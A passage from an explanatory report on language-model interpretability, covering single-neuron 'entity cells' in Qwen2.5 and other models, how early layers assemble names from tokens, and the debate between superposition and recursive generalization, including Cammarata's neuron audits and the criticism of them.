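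| Jesus and Jesus in Islam | No | 8526 and 5588, both in layer 1 | Both |

Among the 200 entities, only four pairs end in the same word, and in three of those pairs the two entities share a neuron. No pair with different last words shares one, not even New York and New York City. Four pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern fits the way the search works.

The researchers read activations at the last token of the name, which is "Troy" for both the city and Helen of Troy. An early layer has added little information from "Helen of" to the residual stream at that token, so the streams for the two names are similar. A neuron that responds to "Troy" could therefore score highest for both names, even if the model also had a separate neuron for Helen. In an invented example, the Troy neuron has activations of 9 and 9.5 on two prompts about Helen, for a score of about 342, while a neuron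 for Helen herself has activations of 6 and 8, for a score of 49. The search keeps only the highest-scoring neuron, so the list would show the Troy neuron as Helen's.

Turning down neuron 17460 damaged recall about Troy enough to pass the suppression test, but the effect on recall about Helen was too small to pass. The neuron is probably a detector for the city or its name that the search assigned to Helen by mistake.

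The same neuron passed the test for both the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético. Turning it down must have damaged recall about each of them, so the neuron is not specific to either. The test missed this because it compares the damage to recall about the target with the damage for other entities used as controls. With Madrid as the control for Atlético, the neuron would presumably have failed.

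The shared word could explain the Madrid pair, but so could a connection in meaning, since a football club and its home city often appear together in text. Testing the club's nickname, "Atleti", could help distinguish these explanations. If neuron 10473 also ranked first for the nickname, the connection would not depend on the word "Madrid". The Japan pair is the least troubling of the three, because the empire and the modern country are arguably one entity at different times.

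A single human neuron can respond to two people whose names are not spelled alike. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in *Friends*, but not to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. Kudrow and Aniston share no part of their names, so the neuron's response to both is more likely due to the television series. The Winfrey neuron also responded weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

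The pairs with different neurons are consistent with both explanations. Mexico and New Mexico end in the same word but have different neurons, so the last token does not always determine which neuron a name has. New Mexico's neuron is in layer 4, where the model has had more opportunity to combine "New" with "Mexico". New York and New York City are weaker evidence that the neurons distinguish entities, because the names end in different tokens and the neurons could be responding to "York" and "City". The neuron for "Jesus in Islam" is similarly ambiguous, because the researchers read it at the word "Islam" and the list has no entry for Islam to show whether the two share a neuron.

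### Results in other models

The findings are weaker outside Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with the same 200 entities on four models from other families. The table also includes the base Qwen2.5 model for comparison. To pass the activation test here, activating an entity's cells had to restore at least 30% of the probability that the real name gives to the answer. It also had to beat both activating another entity's cells and activating none by a set margin.

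| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Cells that also passed activation | Same top neuron after a change to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | Most variants of the names tested |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In Qwen2.5, 37.5% of the 200 entities have a cell that passes both tests. The share is 11.5% in OLMo, 6% in OpenLLaMA and 2.5% in each of the other two models. OLMo's 23 successes are less convincing because turning down its Obama cell also reduced recall about the control entity. The top neurons in these four models tend to be deeper and spread over more layers than those in Qwen2.5.

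Results within the Qwen family are closer. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same top neuron as the base version for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. The extra training for chat therefore left these neurons mostly intact, but this is not an independent replication, since the chat model began as a copy of the base model. In Qwen3-8B, a later model, 42 entities passed a stricter filter. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, so the researchers used London and Paris, which gave a clearer separation. Because they chose this pair for its clear result, the comparison illustrates the effect but is only a weak test of it.

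Yona and colleagues suggest that the languages in the training data may explain why Qwen2.5 does better. Their search could also be missing the mechanism in the other models, because it looks for one neuron per entity. If Llama represents Obama through a combination of ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other people, none of the ten would make a good entity cell, but the model could still recognize him.

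No other group appears to have published a replication or a direct criticism of entity cells between April and October 2026. The closest comparison is *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which tested claims about parallels between brains and language models on 17 models, including several from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Fixing the activation of the single neuron most selective for a concept made the output worse and did not make the concept appear. Adding a direction spread across many neurons did make the concept appear. For example, a direction for Paris moved a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower.

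That conflicts with the idea that one neuron is usually enough, but the experiments differ. Wu and colleagues did not test entity cells, and Yona and colleagues activated theirs only after setting the position to an average entity. An average entity already contains most of what the model needs to treat X as a name, so the single neuron only has to specify which entity X is. That is a smaller change than introducing a concept into neutral text.

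Wu and colleagues also found that the neurons they selected looked much less selective on new text. They measured the gap, in standard deviations, between a neuron's activations on the concept and on other text. In a representative model, this gap fell from about 6 on the text used to select the neurons to about 2 on held-out text. It fell because the best-scoring neuron out of hundreds of thousands owes part of its score to luck. Yona and colleagues partly avoid this problem by selecting neurons with templates and testing them on separate questions, although their choice of α brings some of it back.

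Another negative result concerns "knowledge neurons", which earlier researchers selected for their influence on a particular fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports an attempt to move facts between prompts by copying the activations of the 20 most influential neurons from a question about one country's capital to a question about another's. This failed for all five pairs of countries. Many of the influential neurons were general-purpose and recurred across unrelated facts, so they carried little information about any particular country. The result shows that a neuron can influence a fact without being specific to it. It doesn't contradict the results for entity cells, which were selected by a different method.

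### What the controls leave out

The experiments on entity cells compare a target entity with a few others. They show that the Obama neuron matters for facts about Obama and hardly at all for facts about Trump, but they don't show that it stays inactive on recipes, legal contracts, Python code or Bengali, where a polysemantic neuron might also activate.

Neuroscientists face the same objection, because they cannot show a patient every possible picture. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) points out that the patient with the Aniston neuron saw only about 100 images and cites an estimate that 50 to 150 other images would have activated the neuron.

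The 399 generic prompts are also too few to show that a neuron in a language model responds to only one entity. The researchers used them to standardize activations and read each prompt at a single token, which gives 399 readings per neuron. A neuron that fired on one unrelated token in a thousand would have about a two in three chance of not firing on any of the 399. In a billion tokens of web text, it would fire on unrelated material about a million times, which could easily be more often than it fires on the entity it is supposed to represent.

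Language models allow the full test. A researcher can run Qwen2.5 on a very large body of text, record every token on which neuron 10941 fires, and read a random sample of those tokens in context, drawn from all levels of activation. The sample would show whether most of the neuron's activity occurs on text about Barack Obama, and what, if anything, the other text has in common with him.

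## How a detector for a name comes to respond to its parts

Almost all the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 are in the first six layers, where the model is still combining tokens into words and names. A neuron there can respond only to the evidence that has reached its position by that layer. If one token supplies most of that evidence, the neuron may fire on that token even when the rest of the name is missing.

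### From tokens to a name

If each word in the name "Michael Jordan" is one token, the residual stream at the second token starts as the embedding of "Jordan". An attention head in an early layer then copies information about "Michael" from the first token's position into this stream. The neurons in the next feed-forward block can now respond to the two tokens together. Once their output is added, the stream begins to represent the player. Later layers add facts about him, such as his sport and his team.

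The embeddings already contain a little of this information. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) measured this on names such as "Pietro Mennea", the Italian sprinter, which the tokenizer cuts into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For each token, the researchers took the 50 vocabulary entries that its embedding scored highest and calculated the rate at which attributes of the subject appeared among them. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the best token in a name had an average rate of 28.6, compared with 11.5 for the mean of the name's embeddings. Rates in later layers were much higher than either. So a single distinctive token can carry some information about a person before the model combines it with other tokens.

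### Evidence that models assemble words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the result of this process in Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words that its tokenizer splits into pieces and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each item and used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% in layer 13 of 32. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. The pieces up to that point also often occur together, so the vector at the last token seems to reflect the completed word and not just a familiar run of tokens.

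That vector often identifies the word, too. When Kaplan and colleagues inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, the model wrote out the original word in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, this didn't work with a vector from any layer. In another test, they misspelled single-token words by swapping, deleting or adding letters. At best, the model's vector was closest to the embedding of the correct word for about 40% of the misspelled words.

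Feed-forward layers seem to do much of the combining of a word's parts. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for feed-forward outputs that matched the embedding of the whole word. Removing these outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers, cut the share of words they could identify from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number at random had little effect. This test is partly circular, because they chose outputs that resembled the word and then measured resemblance to the word. But they also split the names of countries and asked the model for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% after random removals, and 41% after they removed the outputs that matched the country's name.

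In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text to identify the current token and its neighbors from the vectors in each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then tested the classifiers on prompts about subjects such as *Star Wars*, including 5,063 that Llama 2 had completed correctly. At the last token of the subject, the classifiers' accuracy on that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers. Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens, including the earlier ones in the same name, but it did at the last token of words made of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure.

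"Erasure" may be too strong, because the information could survive in a form that linear classifiers can't read. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) gave models only the vector from a name's last token and a trained vector that prompts them to write out the name. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced about 64% of the names exactly, but only 9% of random three-token sequences.

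In the same experiment, the last token did not always hold the whole name. When Phi-2 could also copy from the original text, its score rose to 93%. How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it had. For a rare name, a feature that reads the last position may therefore receive little information beyond the last token itself.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and feed-forward layers by comparing pairs of split words. For example, "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" end in the same token, but Llama 2 recovers "poor" well and "error" badly. In layer 1, the model's second layer, copying the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between the two runs on average. For pairs that begin with the same token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the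 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in the earlier token, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one. Both stages appeared in all twelve models they tested, although some models spread them over five to ten layers.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the combination is gradual, and that Kaplan and colleagues are wrong to describe it as looking a word up in a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the feed-forward output by different amounts and found that the similarity to the intact word changed smoothly. But the multiplication happens after the neurons have fired, so it can't show whether individual neurons have thresholds. Varying the attention signal that enters the block would be a better test. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon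 that combines several vectors.

It is less clear how far these results apply to names. Busigin and Pinter could use only words that also exist as a single token, which excludes many names. Copying the attention output closed about 6% of the gap in ordinary sequences such as "the cat", compared with 51% in split words. A name made of two complete words, like "Michael Jordan", could behave like an ordinary sequence or like a split word.

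### Why a weak response to the surname can survive training

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron for Michael Jordan receives 1.2 from the surname token and 0.6 from the first name. Its activation is the total minus a threshold (−b in the earlier formula), or zero if the result is negative.

| Text | Total input | Activation with a threshold of 1.0 | Activation with a threshold of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
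| "Michael Jordan" | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "Jordan" alone | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Michael" alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "Micheal Jordan", if the misspelled first name contributes 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With the lower threshold, the neuron responds four times as strongly to the full name as to the bare surname. Raising the threshold to 1.2 removes the response to the surname, but it also reduces the response to the full name by 0.2, or a quarter.

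The weak response does little harm because it moves the residual stream only a quarter as far as the response to the full name, and the bare surname sometimes does refer to the player. The lower threshold also makes the neuron more tolerant of misspellings. The model benefits from recognizing incomplete or misspelled names, and some false matches are a side effect.

The best threshold depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose the ideal activation is 0.8 on the full name and 0 on "Jordan" when it means something else, and the penalty for an error is its square. If the full name occurs F times in the training text and the other uses occur J times, a threshold t between 1.0 and 1.2 has a total penalty of

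J(1.2 − t)² + F(t − 1.0)²

The penalty is lowest when

t = (1.2J + 1.0F) / (J + F)

If the two cases are equally common, the best threshold is 1.1, and the neuron still gives 0.1 for the bare surname. If the other uses are nine times as common, the best threshold is 1.18 and the response falls to 0.02. The response never reaches zero in this example, because the penalty for a very small error is tiny.

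A real model can also change how much each token contributes. If the first name contributed 0.8, a threshold of 1.2 would give 0.8 for the full name and 0 for the bare surname, removing the false response without weakening the neuron's response to the full name. Training would probably find a solution like this if the false response often made the model's predictions worse. "Jordan" is a good candidate, since many texts about the kingdom would push the weights in that direction. Few texts would do so for a rare surname, and a surname like "Einstein" nearly always refers to one person, so there is little to correct.

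### Neurons for compound words

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether neurons can distinguish a phrase from its parts. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and are small by current standards. They chose 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by its second word. They recorded the neurons' activations at the last token and trained classifiers that could use only a limited number of neurons, sometimes just one.

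A neuron can perfectly separate a two-word phrase from its parts if only the two words together exceed its threshold. Gurnee and colleagues give the example ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are each 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. The result is 1 for both words together and 0 for either word alone. Many single neurons separated a phrase almost perfectly from its parts.

But every test passage contained at least one of the two words, so the test couldn't show what else the neurons responded to. In a much larger body of text, the researchers found that the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, some of which activated a neuron more strongly than "social security" did. Adding the activations of three neurons largely solved this problem. The sum was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens they observed, because other text that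 activated one of the three neurons usually didn't activate the others.

The models' weights offer some support for the threshold account. Neurons in early layers tended to have large reading vectors and strongly negative biases, so their inputs made large contributions but had to clear a high threshold. A shift toward this pattern could stop the Jordan neuron from responding to the surname alone. This evidence is indirect because Gurnee and colleagues measured the pattern across whole layers and did not connect it to particular partial matches.

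### How later layers can correct a false match

A false match in an early layer doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes the Jordan neuron's output as input and has a threshold of 0.5. The 0.8 from the full name is enough to activate it, but the 0.2 from the surname alone is not. The later neuron could also add up the outputs of several detectors, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their three neurons, so that one false match would not be enough to activate it. Or a component that has identified Jordan as the country could add a vector in the opposite direction to cancel the false match.

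The model has several layers in which to do this. Kaplan and colleagues could usually decode a word after three to five layers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the tokens of a recalled fact emerge at around layer 15. These figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is approximate.

The model can correct its reading of a name at the name itself only if the word that clarifies it comes first, as "king" does in "the king of Jordan". In "Jordan's king", the model can use "king" only from that word onward, when the feature may already have fired on "Jordan".

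There is little direct evidence on how often such corrections happen. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation and whether they were alive, but switching off these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest that the model had already computed the fact elsewhere, or that other neurons duplicated it. In either case, one mistaken neuron would do less damage. But the experiments on split country names and on the Obama neuron show that early outputs can matter a great deal when they are strong and correct. Researchers could test this directly by switching off a name neuron only in texts where it fires by mistake, then checking whether the model's predictions change.

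### Which false matches this explains

Namesakes are the simplest case. The token "Jordan" contributes 1.2 to the invented neuron whether the text is about the basketball player, the country or the novelist Robert Jordan. Partial matching also fits the finding that Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron in Qwen2.5.

Fragments can cause false matches in the same way, but the tokenizer determines which fragments occur. Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens when it's capitalized, but into "ha", "w", "ai" and "i" when it isn't. A neuron that learned to recognize the lowercase spelling could receive part of its usual input from "ai" in an unrelated word. Similarly, a Jordan feature could fire in the middle of "fjords" if the tokenizer produces a token there that it also produces for some spelling of "Jordan". Shared letters would not be enough, because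 the model receives a vector for each token, not its letters. Two tokens with similar spellings could still cause a false match if training had given them similar embeddings.

A fragment is especially likely to activate its own features when the model fails to combine it with the rest of the word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted "raft" and "iet" as continuations, as if the "d" began a new word, "draft" or "diet".

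Researchers can test whether partial matching causes a false match. Suppose a feature for "Michael Jordan" fires weakly on "Jordan" in a text about the kingdom. If partial matching is the cause, adding "Michael" before "Jordan" should raise the activation, and replacing "Jordan" with "Lebanon" should bring it to zero. If the activation stays the same when every token from the name is removed, something else must be causing it. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and partial matching can't explain this because the phrases have no word in common.

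## Two accounts of why unrelated text shares a neuron

Researchers have two main explanations for why one neuron might respond to phrases as different as "prime factors" and "International Coven". One is superposition, in which a model has more concepts than dimensions, so unrelated concepts share neurons. The other is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related patterns during training, until its most distant responses seem to have nothing in common. Nick Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, says he helped propose both ideas and once bet on superposition, but now thinks recursive generalization was basically right.

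### The argument for superposition

The argument begins with a network's limited space for concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular essay from 2023, gives the example of a network with 1,000 neurons, which could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one. The residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. The model's training text mentions far more people, places, films and phrases than that.

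The next premise is that each concept is rare. A given token might relate to Michael Jordan, Korean grammar or HTTP requests, but it almost never relates to all three and usually relates to none.

If concepts are rare, letting their directions overlap slightly causes little error. Suppose the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.05. When one concept is present at strength 10, it adds 0.5 to the measured strength of the other, and a small threshold removes this error. Larger errors occur only when several overlapping concepts are present at once, which is rare. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is room for many concepts. A model that stores many concepts with slight overlaps can therefore do better than one that stores 4,096 perfectly and leaves out the rest.

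Elhage and colleagues tested this argument in 2022 on networks small enough to draw. The simplest one receives a list of numbers x, with one number for each concept. Each number is zero when the concept is absent and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network gives to one concept. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt list x′, and errors on some concepts count more than errors on others.

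With five concepts and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the concepts appeared. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each, at right angles, and ignored the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

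A simplified calculation shows why the pentagon works. Call the concepts A to E in order around it, and let each direction have a length of about 1.2 and each bias be −0.45. If only A is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, which is correct. Its neighbors B and E get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two get negative numbers, which the ReLU turns into zero. So the network rebuilds the list of five concepts perfectly from only two dimensions.

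It fails badly when A and C are present together. B lies between them and gets 0.45 from each, so its reading is 0.45 even though B is absent. A and C point in nearly opposite directions, so they cancel each other enough that both readings are zero. The rebuilt list therefore contains B but not A or C.

How much this matters depends on how rare the concepts are. If each of the five appears independently in half of all inputs, 81% of inputs contain two or more of them. If each appears in 5% of inputs, 2.3% do. At 0.1% each, inputs with exactly one concept outnumber those with two or more by about 500 to 1.

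Elhage and colleagues also varied which concepts occurred together. Their networks tended to place concepts at right angles if they often occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did. If language models behave the same way, a neuron that responds to Michael Jordan should not also respond to LeBron James, who appears in the same articles, but could more safely respond to Korean grammar. The sharing would be arbitrary in meaning but would still depend on which things appear in the same texts.

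These experiments show that networks overlap concepts when there are many of them and each is rare. The researchers built both conditions into the data, so the experiments can't show how much language models rely on this overlap.

### How an unrelated concept activates a name neuron

Consider an invented neuron whose reading vector has length 1 and points exactly in the direction of a famous name. Its threshold is 1.5. If a concept is present at strength s and its direction has cosine c with that of the name, the neuron's activation is

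a = ReLU(cs − 1.5)

For the name itself, c is 1. Suppose an unrelated concept has a cosine of 0.25 with the name.

| What the text contains | Input to the neuron | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The name at strength 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| The unrelated concept at strength 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The unrelated concept at strength 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The name at strength 6 and the unrelated concept at strength 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

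The unrelated concept activates the neuron only when its strength is above 6, and it would need a strength of 24 to match the name's activation of 4.5. If superposition works like this, most unrelated firings should be weak, and the texts that cause them should have no connection to the name.

The weak firings could still outnumber the strong ones. Suppose the name appears on 10 tokens in a million, and 40 unrelated concepts each activate the neuron once, at 0.5. The ten strongest texts would all contain the name, so a researcher who read only those would think the neuron responded only to the name. But the unrelated concepts would cause 80% of its firings and about 31% of its total activation. Training would probably reduce these errors, but not necessarily to zero, for the same reason that a weak response to a surname can survive.

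A cosine of 0.25 is also very large for a coincidence. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. With a cosine of that size, a single unrelated concept at strength 8 would add only 0.125 to the neuron's input, well short of the threshold.

Many such concepts together could still reach it. If 36 of them are present at strength 8 with random overlaps, some push the neuron up and others push it down. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.125 × √36 = 0.75. The threshold of 1.5 is two standard deviations above the average, so the neuron would fire by accident on about 2.3% of tokens, with an average activation of only 0.28. No single concept in the text would explain any of these firings, and a reader looking for the connection would be looking for something that doesn't exist. (Trained directions aren't random,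 so the figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

### When sharing produces strong responses

The prediction that unrelated text activates the neuron only weakly applies only if the neuron mainly represents one concept. A model could instead represent each concept with a combination of neurons. Ten neurons can form 120 different groups of three, so they could represent up to 120 concepts if few of these were present at once. Each neuron would belong to 36 groups and could respond strongly to any of the 36 corresponding concepts.

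Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that together picked out "social security", although other phrases could activate one of them more strongly than "social security" did. Strong responses to unrelated text therefore count against the version of superposition in which a neuron represents one concept and responds only weakly to anything else, but not against superposition in general.

This flexibility makes the hypothesis harder to test on a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues report clear examples of both superposition and neurons with one meaning in language models. They treat polysemantic neurons as a logical consequence of superposition, but finding such neurons isn't enough alone to establish it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes this point and stresses that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

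The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't show which account is right either, because according to the survey, methods of this kind can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition. Their dictionaries have more entries than the model has dimensions, but the model need not have stored that many concepts. A dictionary with 4,096 entries could, for example, split one concept into several finer ones because it has entries to spare.

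### Recursive generalization

Cammarata set out the alternative in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on October 15, 2026. In the passages thezvi quotes, he compares a neuron to a tree branch that grows smaller branches. One neuron detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination of "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem arbitrary without "diy", which contains the letters and abbreviates the phrase.

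This could happen because a neuron uses the same writing vector whatever activates it. Suppose a neuron fires on "diy" and writes a vector that makes words such as "drill" and "shelves" more likely. The same vector would be useful after "do it yourself", so training can improve the model's predictions by letting that phrase activate the neuron too. In superposition, by contrast, two concepts share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, and neither makes the other more useful to detect.

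The essay's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. In 2020, Cammarata and other researchers presented one of its neurons, which responded to cats and cars, as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell.

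The Doberman is useful evidence because a neuron for animal faces should have responded to it, and the pool table is useful because nobody would have predicted it from "cats and cars". But *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an older description in which the neuron also responded to cat legs. Legs can look like an upside-down V, though a reader who allows that could find a V in many pictures. The way to test the V explanation is to predict the neuron's activation on new images before seeing it.

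The V shape may connect the images without being everything the neuron detects. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a summary on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share. This is a more modest claim than saying it was never a neuron for cats and cars. Testing the neuron on a plain V against a white background would help to separate the two claims. If the V activates it as strongly as a cat's face does, the shape is enough. If the cat's face activates it much more strongly, the neuron also responds to fur, eyes or something else about cats.

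Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. To find such connections, he tries to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. He has also come to think of neurons as controlling what passes through the network. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and saying he would rather ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

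That may be a better way to study how a network works. But someone who wants to know whether a feature responds to one famous person still needs to know which texts activate it. A neuron that passes on information about home repairs could do this for "diy", for "do it yourself" and, by mistake, for "Riyadh", which shares the letters "iy" with "diy".

### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts make different predictions about the texts that activate a neuron and about the order in which its responses appear in training.

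| Question | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What connects the texts that activate the neuron? | Often nothing in spelling, meaning or use | A chain in which each response resembles another |
| Does the neuron respond to intermediate cases? | Only by coincidence | Usually |
| Do the concepts occur in the same texts? | Seldom, because that would make sharing costly | Often, because related concepts do |
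| When does each response appear? | In any order | The original pattern first, then its extensions |

Intermediate cases are the most practical of these to look for. Suppose a neuron responds to Michael Jordan and to articles about leather. If its responses spread from the player to his shoes and then to leather, it should also respond to Air Jordans and other sneakers. If it doesn't respond to shoes of any kind, the reader has made up the connection through shoes.

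A missing link doesn't rule out recursive generalization. Training could have weakened the neuron's response to shoes after the response to leather appeared, perhaps because another neuron began responding to shoes instead. But if every missing link could be explained this way, the theory would be impossible to test. Links should therefore be much more common than in random collections of texts, even if a few are missing.

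Gong and colleagues report that some overlaps between unrelated features recur across models, which is evidence against pure chance. This is consistent with recursive generalization, since models trained on similar text would learn similar chains. It is also consistent with superposition, because similar training text contains the same pairs of concepts that rarely occur together.

Model size doesn't separate the accounts very well either. Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. But superposition could also make neurons narrower in bigger models, since a model with more neurons can share each one among fewer concepts. This depends on whether the number of concepts the model learns grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and nobody has a reliable count of the concepts.

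The neuron that responds to academic citations, dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests is hard to explain by recursive generalization, because no obvious chain connects these. Cammarata attributes the mixtures in early models to several ordinary and mostly fixable problems, including poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly. A model with only 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer could well have learned badly. But if it mixed unrelated material because it was too small, that explanation is quite close to superposition.

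### What the Goodfire audits counted

Cammarata supports his account with estimates of how many neurons people can now understand. The estimate for Qwen3-32B counts neuron poles.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen3, like Llama, computes the activation by multiplying two readings of the residual stream:

a = g × u

The gate g is close to zero on most text and positive on the text that opens it, while u can be positive or negative. Suppose the word "Jordan" opens a neuron's gate, so that g is 3. In basketball articles u is 2, so the activation, g × u, is 6, and the neuron adds six times its writing vector. In articles about the Middle East u is −2, so the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. Its positive pole therefore responds to the player and its negative pole to the country.

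Each of this neuron's two poles would count as having one main job in an audit of poles. Someone counting neurons instead could say that this one has two meanings, or that it has a single function, which is to tell the two Jordans apart. A list of its highest activations would show only basketball.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, roughly 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, though in many of them the two functions could still differ.

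Cammarata found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3, which has over a trillion parameters. He left the details to a technical companion paper, which IBTimes UK said was still to come when it covered the essay. He calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

The other estimate concerns GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, much smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as one main meaning. GPT-2 XL uses an activation function that never goes far below zero, so its neurons effectively have one pole each and the audit could count neurons directly.

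In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he and his colleagues interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the same model, or about 5,200. That figure came from an automatic score of how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new figure comes from judging whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron judged to have one main meaning can still score poorly, because a description such as "V shapes" could be right and yet poorly predict how strongly the neuron responds to each picture.

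The rise from 1.7% to 70% combines better explanations with an easier test. Some readers took from the essay a rise from 1.7% to 90%, but those two figures also come from different models, and the 90% counts poles while the 1.7% counts neurons. Thezvi makes the same objection but considers the work an important advance. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 scoring method to the new explanations for GPT-2 XL. If the score stayed near 2%, most of the improvement would come from the easier test.

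A high share of neurons that respond mainly to one concept doesn't rule out superposition, either. The invented neuron with a threshold of 1.5 responds to the name at 4.5 and to an unrelated concept at only 0.5, so an auditor could reasonably put it in the 90%. The two accounts differ on whether the "small related offshoots" are really related, and the 90% figure doesn't show how the auditors decided that.

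People are good at finding connections between things after they have seen them. One way to measure this would be to add artificial mixtures to the audit, each made by combining the activating texts of two neurons chosen at random, without telling the auditors which ones are artificial. Suppose the auditors gave half of these mixtures a single main job by mistake, and that they made the same mistake with half of the real neurons that have unrelated jobs. If p is the true share with one job, then

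0.90 = p + 0.5(1 − p)

and p is 80%. The same error rate would reduce the 70% for GPT-2 XL to 40%. The correction is larger there because more neurons are left for the auditors to get wrong.

### Objections from other researchers

The strongest public criticism of the essay is Nanda's objection that its standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

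The essay partly answers him. Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, which belong together because the network processes them similarly. The disagreement is therefore less about the facts than it first appears. Nanda could call a neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" polysemantic, and Cammarata could call its meanings a group, while both agreed on every text that activates it.

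But the claim that the network represents two concepts as similar needs evidence other than the neuron they share, because concepts in superposition share neurons too. If the shared neuron is the only evidence of similarity, the similarity can't explain why they share it. A researcher could check, for instance, whether the two concepts also activate many of the same neurons elsewhere in the model, and do so more often than other equally common concepts.

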